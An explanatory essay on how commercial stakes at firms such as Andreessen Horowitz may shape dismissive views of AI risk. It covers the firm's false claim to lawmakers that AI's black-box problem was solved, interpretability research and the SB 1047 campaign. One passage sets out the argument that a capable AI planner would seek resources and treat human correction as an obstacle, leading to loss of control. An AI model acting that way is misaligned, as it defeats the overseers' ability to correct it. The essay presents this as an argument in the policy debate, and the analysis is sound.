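# Commercial stakes behind dismissive views of AI risk at technology firms and venture funds

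## Who gains from light AI regulation, and how a stake can shape a view

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, governments have argued over whether the law should limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The possible harms include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and humans losing control of AI altogether. Some people in technology companies and venture funds dismiss these dangers, regarding severe or catastrophic risk from AI as negligible, unscientific or already solved. Many of them also have a financial stake in how governments regulate AI, through equity, fund profits, salary or sales. Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture firm with large AI investments, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, are two of the best-known examples. Critics suspect that the money explains the view. The investors and executives tend to reply that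 they put their money into AI because they understand it, and that a bad argument for danger is still bad even if the people rejecting it profit from doing so.

Someone can prefer light regulation without dismissing AI risk, since they may think AI dangerous and still expect a particular law to do more harm than good. The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of US venture funds, takes roughly this position in its policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence*. It warns that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for start-ups to raise money, and it wants some federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It also asks for a national strategy that addresses the safety of the most advanced models. The financial interest is in how AI is regulated, and denying the danger serves that interest because legislators who see no danger have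 little reason to pass a law.

### What strict rules would cost, and whom

A venture fund pools money from outside investors to buy shares in young private companies and sell the shares years later at a profit. Marples (2022) explains in *Taxation of Carried Interest*, a report for the US Congress, that the fund's managers are its general partners. Pension funds, endowments and rich individuals supply most of the capital as limited partners and have no say in where it goes. The managers commonly take a yearly fee of 2% of the invested assets plus 20% of the profits. This share of the profits, called carried interest, is usually paid only once returns have passed an agreed minimum.

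AI firms received $258.7bn of venture investment in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. That was 61% of all venture investment worldwide, up from 30% in 2022. Deals above $100m made up 73% of the value invested in AI, and the five largest made up about a quarter, so a big fund's returns can depend on a few companies and the rules they face.

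Rules can lower a fund's exit value, the price it gets when it sells its shares through a stock market listing or a takeover, because buyers pay less for a company with compliance costs or restricted products. Rules can also slow a start-up down, which matters because funds have a limited life. In a survey covered in Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes.

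The best measurement of how regulation affects venture investment comes from an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman used data on 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare investment in EU and US ventures before and after that date. According to the NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of their work, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Ventures that worked with data and companies raising money for the first time suffered most. But the researchers found no statistically significant fall among EU investors, and the fall among American investors eased with time. (Wagman and Jia acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.) *Regulatory uncertainty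 is what actually holds back innovation*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, reviewed the wider research and also judged that GDPR had probably hurt innovation. Investors therefore have evidence when they complain that rules cost them money, and the same evidence shows that they have a real financial stake in regulation.

Anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model. Once the developer has published them, it cannot recall them, fix a flaw in every copy or stop a user from training the safeguards away. Liability for what other people do with a model is therefore a greater risk for these developers than for a company that runs its model on its own servers and can cut off a customer.

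How much a shutdown requirement affects open-weight developers depends heavily on how legislators draft it. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* explains that California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest developers to build in a way to shut their models down promptly and fully. A developer can shut down the copies on its own machines, but not those that others have downloaded. If a law extended the requirement to every downloaded copy, open-weight developers could comply only by not publishing their models.

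The most direct threat to chip sellers is an export ban. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, measured how the share prices of American suppliers responded when the US government added their Chinese customers to its list of restricted customers. Over the twenty days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares returned 2.5% less than a statistical model predicted from general market movements, a loss of about $130bn across the group. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell, and for three years they did not form new relationships at home or in allied countries to replace the customers they had lost. The sample covers electronics and machinery suppliers generally, so the 2.5% is only a rough guide for AI chips. Chip sellers would also lose from any rule that slowed the building of data centres.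 The OECD analysts counted $109.3bn of venture money going into AI infrastructure and hosting in 2025.

An event study suggests that AI regulation may benefit some companies relative to others. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026), examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. Companies that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns at the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk uses of AI and for firms with earlier experience of compliance. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU regulation helps a firm cope with the new law. Because the study compares firms with each other, it does not show whether the proposal raised or lowered the value of AI companies as a whole.

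Companies that only use AI can also lose from restrictions. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) treated the ban as a natural experiment. Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% while the ban lasted.

Firms that gain from rules may try to write them. Opponents of AI laws often warn of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, for example by shutting out their rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) analyses AI regulation using the classic account of the economists George Stigler and Mancur Olson. They argued that an industry organises because its few members each have a lot at stake, while the public is too large, and each person's stake too small, for it to do the same.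 Dickinson therefore expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The same logic applies equally to campaigns against rules, because venture funds are also a small group with a lot at stake, and the harm from a missing safety law would fall on the same unorganised public.

### A fund's payoff in invented figures

Suppose a fund buys a stake in an AI company for $2bn and sells it for $10bn. These figures, and the rest in this example, are made up. The gain is $8bn, and the partners' carried interest is 20% of that:

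0.20 × ($10bn − $2bn) = $1.6bn

Now suppose a safety rule cuts the exit value by 10%, to $9bn:

0.20 × ($9bn − $2bn) = $1.4bn

The rule has cost the partners $200m. Because they share only in the gain, a 10% fall in the price cuts their carried interest by 12.5%.

The partners stand to lose much less. If the company fails, the fund loses its $2bn, nearly all of which belongs to the limited partners. Marples cites press reports that general partners supplied about 3% of the money private equity firms raised in 2005. At that rate, the partners would have $60m of their own money in the stake. They can lose that sum and their hoped-for carried interest, but as shareholders they do not owe damages for what the company does. If its AI caused a catastrophe, other people would bear almost all of the harm.

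Let p be the chance of a disaster that wipes out the investment, and suppose the rule removes that chance entirely. With the rule, the partners collect $1.4bn for certain. Without it, they collect $1.6bn with probability 1 − p. Leaving their own $60m aside, the rule pays for them only if p is above 12.5%. Suppose the disaster would also do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else, and that the rule's only cost to society is the lost $1bn of exit value (which ignores any useful products it delays). Society should then want the rule whenever p is above roughly 0.1%. If p is between roughly 0.1% and 12.5%, the rule benefits society but lowers the partners' expected return.

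One objection is that partners and their families would also die in a disaster that killed everyone, and no carried interest would compensate them for that. A partner who privately thought such a disaster likely would have strong reason to want the rule, unless he believed a rival would build the same system anyway. Lying is therefore a less plausible explanation for denials about human extinction than for denials about harms that would mostly hit strangers. But a partner's financial interest could easily lead him to sincerely disbelieve in the risk of extinction.

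### From stake to statement

A stake can lead to a dismissive statement by at least three routes, and only one of them involves insincerity.

Selection occurs when people enter jobs and investments that suit views they already hold. A person who expects AI to be disastrous is less likely to start a fund that invests in it, so the people who do start such funds will worry less than the average expert, even before they make any profit. A sign of selection is that a speaker wrote the same things as a student or an academic and keeps saying them after selling the shares.

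With motivated reasoning, the stake does change the belief. The speaker judges evidence in favour of the conclusion he wants, usually without noticing. He means what he says, so his private messages will match his speeches. The telltale sign is an uneven standard of proof. He may, for instance, dismiss a laboratory demonstration of dangerous behaviour as artificial but accept an equally artificial test as proof that a product is safe.

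A strategic statement is a claim that someone makes for its effect on others, whether or not they believe it. If dismissals of AI risk were strategic, one would expect them to appear when a bill is close to a vote, change with the audience and differ from what the speaker says in private. Filings to shareholders offer a useful check, because US law punishes companies that mislead investors. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* shows that companies already use these filings to warn about regulation. The consulting firm Gartner, for example, wrote that complying with the Act "may impose significant costs on our business". If a company warned its shareholders about dangers from its own AI while telling legislators that no such dangers existed, that would be fairly strong evidence of strategy, though not conclusive, since lawyers put remote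 risks into these filings as a defence against lawsuits.

The routes also combine. Selection may bring someone mildly sceptical of AI risk into a venture firm, ten years of profits may turn his scepticism into certainty, and a lobbyist may then ask him to state his view more strongly than he would have chosen to.

### What an interested speaker's word is worth

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Whether an AI system can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, depends on the system and on biology, not on an investor's finances.

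People outside the funds also defend light regulation. Dickinson, a law professor, uses the history of earlier scares, from the printing press to the elevator, to argue that legislators cannot foresee a technology well enough to write good rules for it. He thinks the general law of fraud, contract and compensation for harm already covers most of what AI might do. His argument would be just as strong coming from a venture capitalist, so critics should answer it on the substance. One could reply, for example, that courts award compensation after the event, and that no company could pay for a catastrophe larger than its own assets.

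A speaker's interests are irrelevant when he gives reasons that others can check, but not when he asks people to take his word as an expert who has looked into AI and found nothing to fear. They are then relying on him, so it matters whether he would have said the same thing if the danger were real.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much it matters. Take a reader who starts with a 10% belief that AI is dangerous. A disinterested expert says "safe" with probability 0.8 if AI is in fact safe, and with probability 0.3 if it is dangerous. (These numbers are invented as well.) After hearing the expert say "safe", the reader should put the probability of danger at:

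(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%

An investor might say "safe" with probability 0.95 if AI is safe and 0.85 if it is dangerous. For a reader who starts with a 10% estimate that AI is dangerous, hearing "safe" lowers that estimate only to 0.085 ÷ 0.94, or about 9%, by the same calculation. A warning from the investor would change the estimate much more.

| Speaker and statement | Probability of the statement if AI is safe | Probability if AI is dangerous | Reader's belief in danger, starting from 10% |
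|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert says "safe" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Investor says "safe" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 9% |
| Disinterested expert warns | 0.20 | 0.70 | 28% |
| Investor warns | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |

The investor's reassurance is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger. Reassurance from about nine investors, each judging independently, would shift the reader's view as far as reassurance from one disinterested expert. But venture investors share deals and read one another's essays, so their judgments are not independent.

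How much to discount investors' reassurance depends on the 0.85. If investors were as ready as other experts to speak up about a real danger, their reassurance would deserve no discount. History offers some support for a high figure. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how industries responded to evidence about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, they write, companies promoted biased science and insisted that nobody yet knew enough to act. All four dangers were real, so these cases can help estimate how interested parties talk about a real danger. But they are notorious cases picked in hindsight, so they probably overstate how often companies respond this way. They also cannot be used to estimate how likely AI is to be dangerous.

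Readers can allow for an author's commercial stake only if they know about it. Casper and colleagues point to a 2024 article that called for AI policy to be based on science and evidence. The article did not disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research and a co-founder of the data company Databricks. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp. The omission does not count against the article's reasoning, but it deprived readers of information they needed to weigh the signatures.

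### Four tests

Readers can seldom tell from a speech alone which route produced it. The speaker's record over time is more useful, and readers can ask four questions about it.

The timing test is whether the speaker held the view before acquiring the stake. If he did, the stake did not create the view, and selection becomes the most likely link between the two. The stake may still have hardened the view or kept him from revising it as AI improved. A view that appears only after the investment is more suspect, but people do learn about a technology by working with it, and some will honestly conclude that they had been too worried.

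The reversal test is to check whether a speaker's view changed when his stake did. This keeps his character and expertise roughly constant, which a comparison between different people cannot do. But stakes rarely change on their own. An executive who leaves an AI company and begins to warn about it may have quarrelled with his colleagues or seen a new model that alarmed him. If his view stays the same after he sells his shares, that is evidence for selection, but only moderate evidence, because someone who has defended a position in public for years also has a reputation to protect.

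The comparison test is whether groups with similar expertise but different stakes hold different views. Surveys can reveal such a pattern, which no single biography would, but they cannot show why any one person believes what he does. A gap between company and university researchers would be as consistent with selection as with motivated reasoning, unless the survey followed the same people from one job to the next. University researchers are also an imperfect control group. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them.

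The correction test is whether a speaker withdraws a claim, in the place where he made it, after someone has shown it to be false. The claim must be definite enough to be false, and "AI is safe" is too vague. A speaker who had simply reasoned badly would probably withdraw the claim, though he might keep the conclusion, while a strategic speaker would prefer to leave it uncorrected wherever it was still useful. Silence can also come from neglect or cautious lawyers, so one uncorrected error proves little. Repeating the claim after experts have publicly refuted it is stronger evidence of strategy, particularly if he made it to a legislature, where a short letter could correct the record.

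## Andreessen Horowitz and the claim that AI's "black box" problem was resolved

In late 2023, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told President Joe Biden, the US Senate and the British House of Lords that the AI industry had solved a central problem in AI safety. This was false, as one of the firm's partners later admitted. Claims about AI risk are seldom definite enough to be plainly false, so this one suits the correction test unusually well.

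AI models are called black boxes because people can see their inputs and outputs but not the reasons for a particular output. Engineers create a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. They do not write the rules the model follows, and the process does not record what any of the numbers means. A developer therefore cannot read a model the way a programmer reads code to check that it has not learned something dangerous. Interpretability researchers try to make such checks possible by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

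### What the firm told lawmakers

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and asked officials to study the risks of open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz responded on 3 November with an open letter. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed it, along with Yann LeCun (then Meta's head of AI research), the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and others.

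Yudkowsky and Soares's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the disputed sentence. It is part of the online supplement to their book, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The signatories acknowledged that AI safety advocates often raise the black box problem, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". They did not name the advancements, but added that these ensured the integrity of open-source models, by which the firm mostly means open-weight models.

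The firm included the same sentence in its written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, then repeated the claim at a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, worded it slightly differently: "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

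Casado told the senators that America's AI endeavours were intertwined with the country's democratic fabric. The firm used the same passage in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, with the United Kingdom in place of America.

Casado used the black-box claim to support his argument that open code is more secure because thousands or even millions of people can inspect it and report flaws. He thought this scrutiny made heavy regulation unnecessary. The argument has some force for ordinary software, but the part of an AI model that people download is mostly a file of numbers, and extra readers help much less if none of them can tell what the numbers do. Casado addressed this problem in one sentence, which asserted that the industry had solved it.

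Part of the argument holds even if the black box problem was not resolved. Outsiders can test how an open model behaves, and more testers will find more flaws. However, they can only test the situations they think of, and a malicious user can study the same model. Casado's other points do not depend on the black box. He argued that large companies would use strict rules to shut out smaller rivals, and that university researchers need open models to study because they cannot afford to build large ones.

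### What researchers could explain at the time

One of the best interpretability results of the period came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in October 2023. As text passes through a model, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers would like to read concepts off these lists, but the individual positions in them, the neurons, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's team trained a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

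x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant list, and each d is a fixed pattern, which researchers call a feature. Each f is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly the feature is present. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the reconstructed list. The squared term measures the error in the reconstruction. The λ term makes it costly to use many features at once, so for any given piece of text nearly all the f's are zero, and a feature that does appear is more likely to stand for one recognisable thing.

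The team extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. One feature responded to Hebrew text and another to DNA sequences. When the researchers manually increased a feature's activation, the model wrote more text of the corresponding kind.

The result was an advance, but it came from a toy model with a single layer, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. A list of features also does not explain how a model combines them to reach an answer, and the researchers could not be sure that the list was complete. They had not shown that anyone could inspect a commercial chatbot and certify it as safe, which is roughly what the firm's argument depended on.

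Later work on larger models measured the gap. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced some of those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-4. The 16 million features evidently left out much of what GPT-4 had learned.

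Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more encouraging example from late 2024, when many chatbots said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and had used another AI to summarise the patterns in English. When the model got the comparison wrong, some of the most active neurons were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

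Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that a programmer could have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program without any research. The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could have explained every number in it. He and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They expect disaster, and their guess should carry little weight. The Transluce result is better evidence that researchers can sometimes find the cause of an error, and that doing so for one piece of bad arithmetic was still a feat a year after the firm's letter.

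### The problem three years on

Researchers with much more sympathy for the AI companies agree that the problem remains open. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's methods need conceptual and practical improvement before many of the hoped-for benefits can arrive, and that researchers still have to work out how to apply the methods to particular goals. The paper's more than twenty contributors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Interpretability researchers have some interest in describing their field as unfinished, since they want funding for it. But the heads of the companies have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own ignorance, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all acknowledged it.

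Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who contributed to *Open Problems*, gave a more recent account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). He reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that his team now prioritises safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools and runs them on its products, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. One of the leading groups in the field therefore still did not regard the problem as solved in December 2026, although methods had improved greatly since 2023.

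### A concession but no known correction

The strongest rebuttal came from Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus", according to *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article Lovely co-wrote about the firm's campaign against California's SB 1047. Nanda also thought that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

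When critics pressed Casado, he acknowledged that the statement was untrue, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. Lovely describes him as having retracted it. Several months later, Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter profile. Neither he nor the firm responded to a request for comment. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the statement "clearly incorrect" but added that he didn't "care much about that issue".

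As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted the American or British government to correct the record. They are critics of the firm, and they might not know about a private letter. The public record is consistent with their account but cannot confirm it. UK Parliament's *Large language models* page, which lists the Lords inquiry's reports and letters up to its close in November 2024, contains nothing from Andreessen Horowitz. The page does not list written evidence, so a corrected version of the firm's submission could exist elsewhere.

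The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee does not seem to have believed the claim. Its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes the way a model arrives at an answer as a black box, because people cannot always trace how it uses a particular input. The committee warned that, for the same reason, a sudden failure in a model connected to water or electricity supplies could be extremely difficult to fix. It also listed interpretability among the challenges that would have to be resolved before a British government model could deliver much value.

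The committee was more receptive to the firm's other arguments. On regulatory capture, it quoted the firm's warning against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies and judged the risk "real and growing". It considered fears of human extinction exaggerated. It also thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate, although it saw a credible security risk in their uncontrolled spread. It observed that the arguments over open and closed models were partly a product of the interests of the people making them.

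Any effect in Washington is harder to trace, and the false claim may not have changed any policy. The Senate AI Working Group heard from more than 150 experts across its forums, and Casado's claim took up one sentence of one written statement. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told the forum that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, but he attached conditions about how the leading developers built their models. He also warned of immediate and long-term risks from unchecked AI.

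### Carelessness, hype or another meaning

Careless drafting would explain much of this. Carmack's admission shows that at least one expert signed without checking the text, and people who sign open letters usually endorse the conclusion rather than every sentence. The swapped country names suggest that the firm's staff worked quickly from old material. But someone revised the black-box sentence between the letter and the Senate statement, changing "resolved this issue" to "now solved this problem", and so had a chance to notice what it meant. Casado, whose name is on the Senate version, has a doctorate in computer science.

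Another possibility is that interpretability researchers had oversold their work and misled the firm. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT and the lead author of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suggested this in May 2024, when Anthropic published features from one of its commercial models. He admired the experiments but complained that the company kept showing hand-picked examples and had not shown, for instance, that its method could compete with existing techniques at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He thought this way of presenting research had real-world consequences and seemed to have led to the claim in the firm's memo.

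Other researchers objected that Anthropic's team had been clear about how much remained to do. Chris Olah, who led the team, had told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", even if the scariest one no longer looked like a roadblock. One critic of Casper's argument thought the firm had lied to governments rather than been misled by hype. Casper accepted much of this and agreed that Olah's team had been good at stating the limits of its work, but he still thought researchers should consider how their claims might be misused when they write. The May 2024 paper came half a year after the letter, so of these two results only the October 2023 one could have misled the firm, and it concerned a one-layer model.

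The firm's own wording rules out the more charitable reading that it meant "black box" in the sense of closed code. The letter defines the black box as a lack of transparency in the logic behind a model's conclusions, and Casado's statement defines it as reasoning that is not "explainable". Publishing a model's weights does end the secrecy of keeping it on a company's own servers. It also helps interpretability, since Transluce could examine Llama's neurons only because Meta had released them. But it does not explain the model's reasoning. Casado also would not have needed to concede an error if he had meant only that open models are publicly available.

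Most likely, someone at the firm half-understood good news about interpretability and wrote it up as a solution, and no one there objected because the claim was so useful. A deliberate lie seems less likely, if only because it would have been foolish. The letter was public, hundreds of researchers could refute the claim, and the firm could have made its case without it. a16z has since argued for open models on the grounds of competition with China, pointing out that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones.

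Carelessness is a weaker excuse for what followed, because Casado could easily have written to the Senate and the Lords once he had accepted that the claim was false. He withdrew it in public, which a purely strategic speaker would have avoided, but apparently did not correct it where lawmakers would rely on it. On the known record, the firm fails the correction test.

Casado's statements also suggest the uneven standard of proof that goes with motivated reasoning. He began his Senate statement by complaining that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data", then offered none for the black-box claim. A year later, in *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, Casado (2024) called on lawmakers to hold AI policy to a standard of evidence that his own statement had not met.

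### Andreessen's case against catastrophic risk

The firm's wider case does not depend on one bad sentence. Marc Andreessen set it out in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He expects AI to raise living standards, speed up science and give every child a patient tutor. He rejects most of the main fears about AI, which range from mass unemployment to extinction. He accepts that AI will help criminals and other bad people, but argues that most of what they would do with it is already illegal and that defenders can use AI too.

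Andreessen's best argument is against the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity, which he calls "a profound category error". Animals evolved over billions of years to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so he sees no reason to expect it to want anything, let alone to want people dead. He adds that the people who predict disaster have no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong.

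The best reply is that AI can be dangerous without being alive or having wants in the human sense. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the forum, which Casado also addressed, that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI systems. The usual argument for this begins with developers training AI to get results, because customers pay for results. Whatever result a system is pursuing, it will do better if it keeps running, has more resources and meets less interference. A system that is good enough at planning will find these steps without any instinct for survival, just as a chess program protects its queen because that helps it win. If the system's objective then differs from what people intended, their attempts to correct it become another obstacle for it to plan around.

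This reply also has a weak point, because it describes a system that pursues one objective consistently over a long period, and a language model that has learned from human writing to follow instructions may not be like that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes the danger seriously, told the Lords committee that the models of 2023 could not make and carry out long-term plans, and that they would probably need that ability to overcome human resistance. He would not promise that researchers would take more than twenty years to develop it. Developers have since built agents that work through long tasks on their own, so Russell's reservation supports Andreessen's position much less than it did.

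Whether such an agent has stable objectives, and which ones, is a factual question about how it works inside. Researchers could check if they had solved the black box problem, but they cannot yet do so reliably. Andreessen therefore bases his confidence that AI has no aims of its own on an analogy with other machines, while his opponents base their fears largely on an argument about what capable planners would do. Neither the analogy nor the argument is strong enough to justify certainty.

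Andreessen has a better point about testability. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that catastrophic AI risk, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. Without them, confident denials of disaster are as hard to check as confident predictions of it. The committee treated the lack of warning signs as a blind spot that needed immediate attention.

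Andreessen's essay also discusses the motives of people who call for AI regulation. He borrows an old story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for a ban on alcohol and bootleggers profited from it. His bootleggers are AI executives who would gain from rules that keep out competitors, and people whose salaries depend on spreading alarm about AI. The comparison leaves out people who would profit from having no rules, such as venture investors.

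### What the firm owned

Andreessen Horowitz, which Lovely describes as a $43bn firm, had invested in both open and closed AI by the end of 2023. It was an early backer of Databricks, which bought the open-model developer MosaicML that summer for $1.3bn. Within days of Casado's Senate statement, it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Andreessen himself had long sat on the board of Meta (Techdirt, *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*), which was giving away the weights of its Llama models.

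Among companies with closed models, the firm had led a $150m investment in the chatbot company Character.AI in March 2023. Techdirt also names it as an investor in OpenAI, whose shares it had reportedly bought that spring. Venture firms do not usually disclose the price or size of their stakes, so outsiders cannot work out how much a restriction on open models would have cost the partners.

A rule against publishing powerful weights would have hurt two of these holdings, Mistral and Databricks, but it might have helped a third, OpenAI, by removing cheap competition. The firm nevertheless attacked such rules. Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's executive order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". He was objecting to a policy that could have raised the value of one of his firm's best-known investments, which is slight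 evidence of his sincerity. The evidence is only slight because a firm that profits from start-ups has far more to lose from barriers to new companies than it could gain on a small share of OpenAI. Andreessen's optimism about technology is also much older than any of these AI investments, as one would expect under selection, though he was already a technology investor when he became known for it.

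## The venture capital campaign against California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to Fortune (2024). Opposition then grew quickly. Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, published a letter opposing the bill, signed by more than 140 founders of AI start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz, which is based in California, hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, as Lovely reports. Readers can check the campaigners' claims about the bill against its published text.

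### What the bill required

The final version, Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), concerned only "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500m of damage, and harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight.

The bill covered a new model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100m. Wiener said in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet been trained with that many operations. The bill required the developer of a covered model to publish a safety protocol, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents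 within 72 hours. The bill barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require developers to get a state licence.

The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for later violations could reach 30%. If that computing power cost $100m, the maximum fine would be $10m for a first violation and $30m for a later one, in addition to any damages.

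Wiener amended the bill several times. The most important differences between the April version, Wiener, Roth and Stern's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the one that the legislature passed in August were these:

| | April 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100m |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
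| False statements | Perjury, a crime | Existing civil law on false documents |
| Shutdown | All copies on computers in the possession of "a person" | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the change to enforcement the most significant of the late amendments. That change, which Anthropic had requested, considerably weakened the bill. Several other amendments addressed complaints from the venture firms and their allies, so a claim about the bill that was fair in June could be false by September.

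### Prison and impossible proofs

Y Combinator falsely warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury, and a person commits perjury only by knowingly swearing to something untrue. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model would not count as perjury.

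Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer made a narrower claim in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August. The letter argued that company officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody could measure precisely, and that a prosecutor might later accuse them of knowingly leaving one out. That was a fair objection. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury, but that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. Wiener removed the clause two weeks after the firm's letter. NVCA, the venture funds' trade body, had also described the risk more accurately than Y Combinator did, warning in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) of possible imprisonment "for misrepresenting a model's capabilities".

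Andreessen Horowitz also exaggerated how safe a model would have to be. Anjney Midha, then a general partner, made the firm's case that June in an edited podcast interview, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed harms. The bill at the time required reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty, as Lovely points out. The April version had been stricter in one respect, since a developer who wanted an exemption from most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous abilities. Even that standard fell well short of proof, and the exemption was optional.

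### Whether start-ups would be caught

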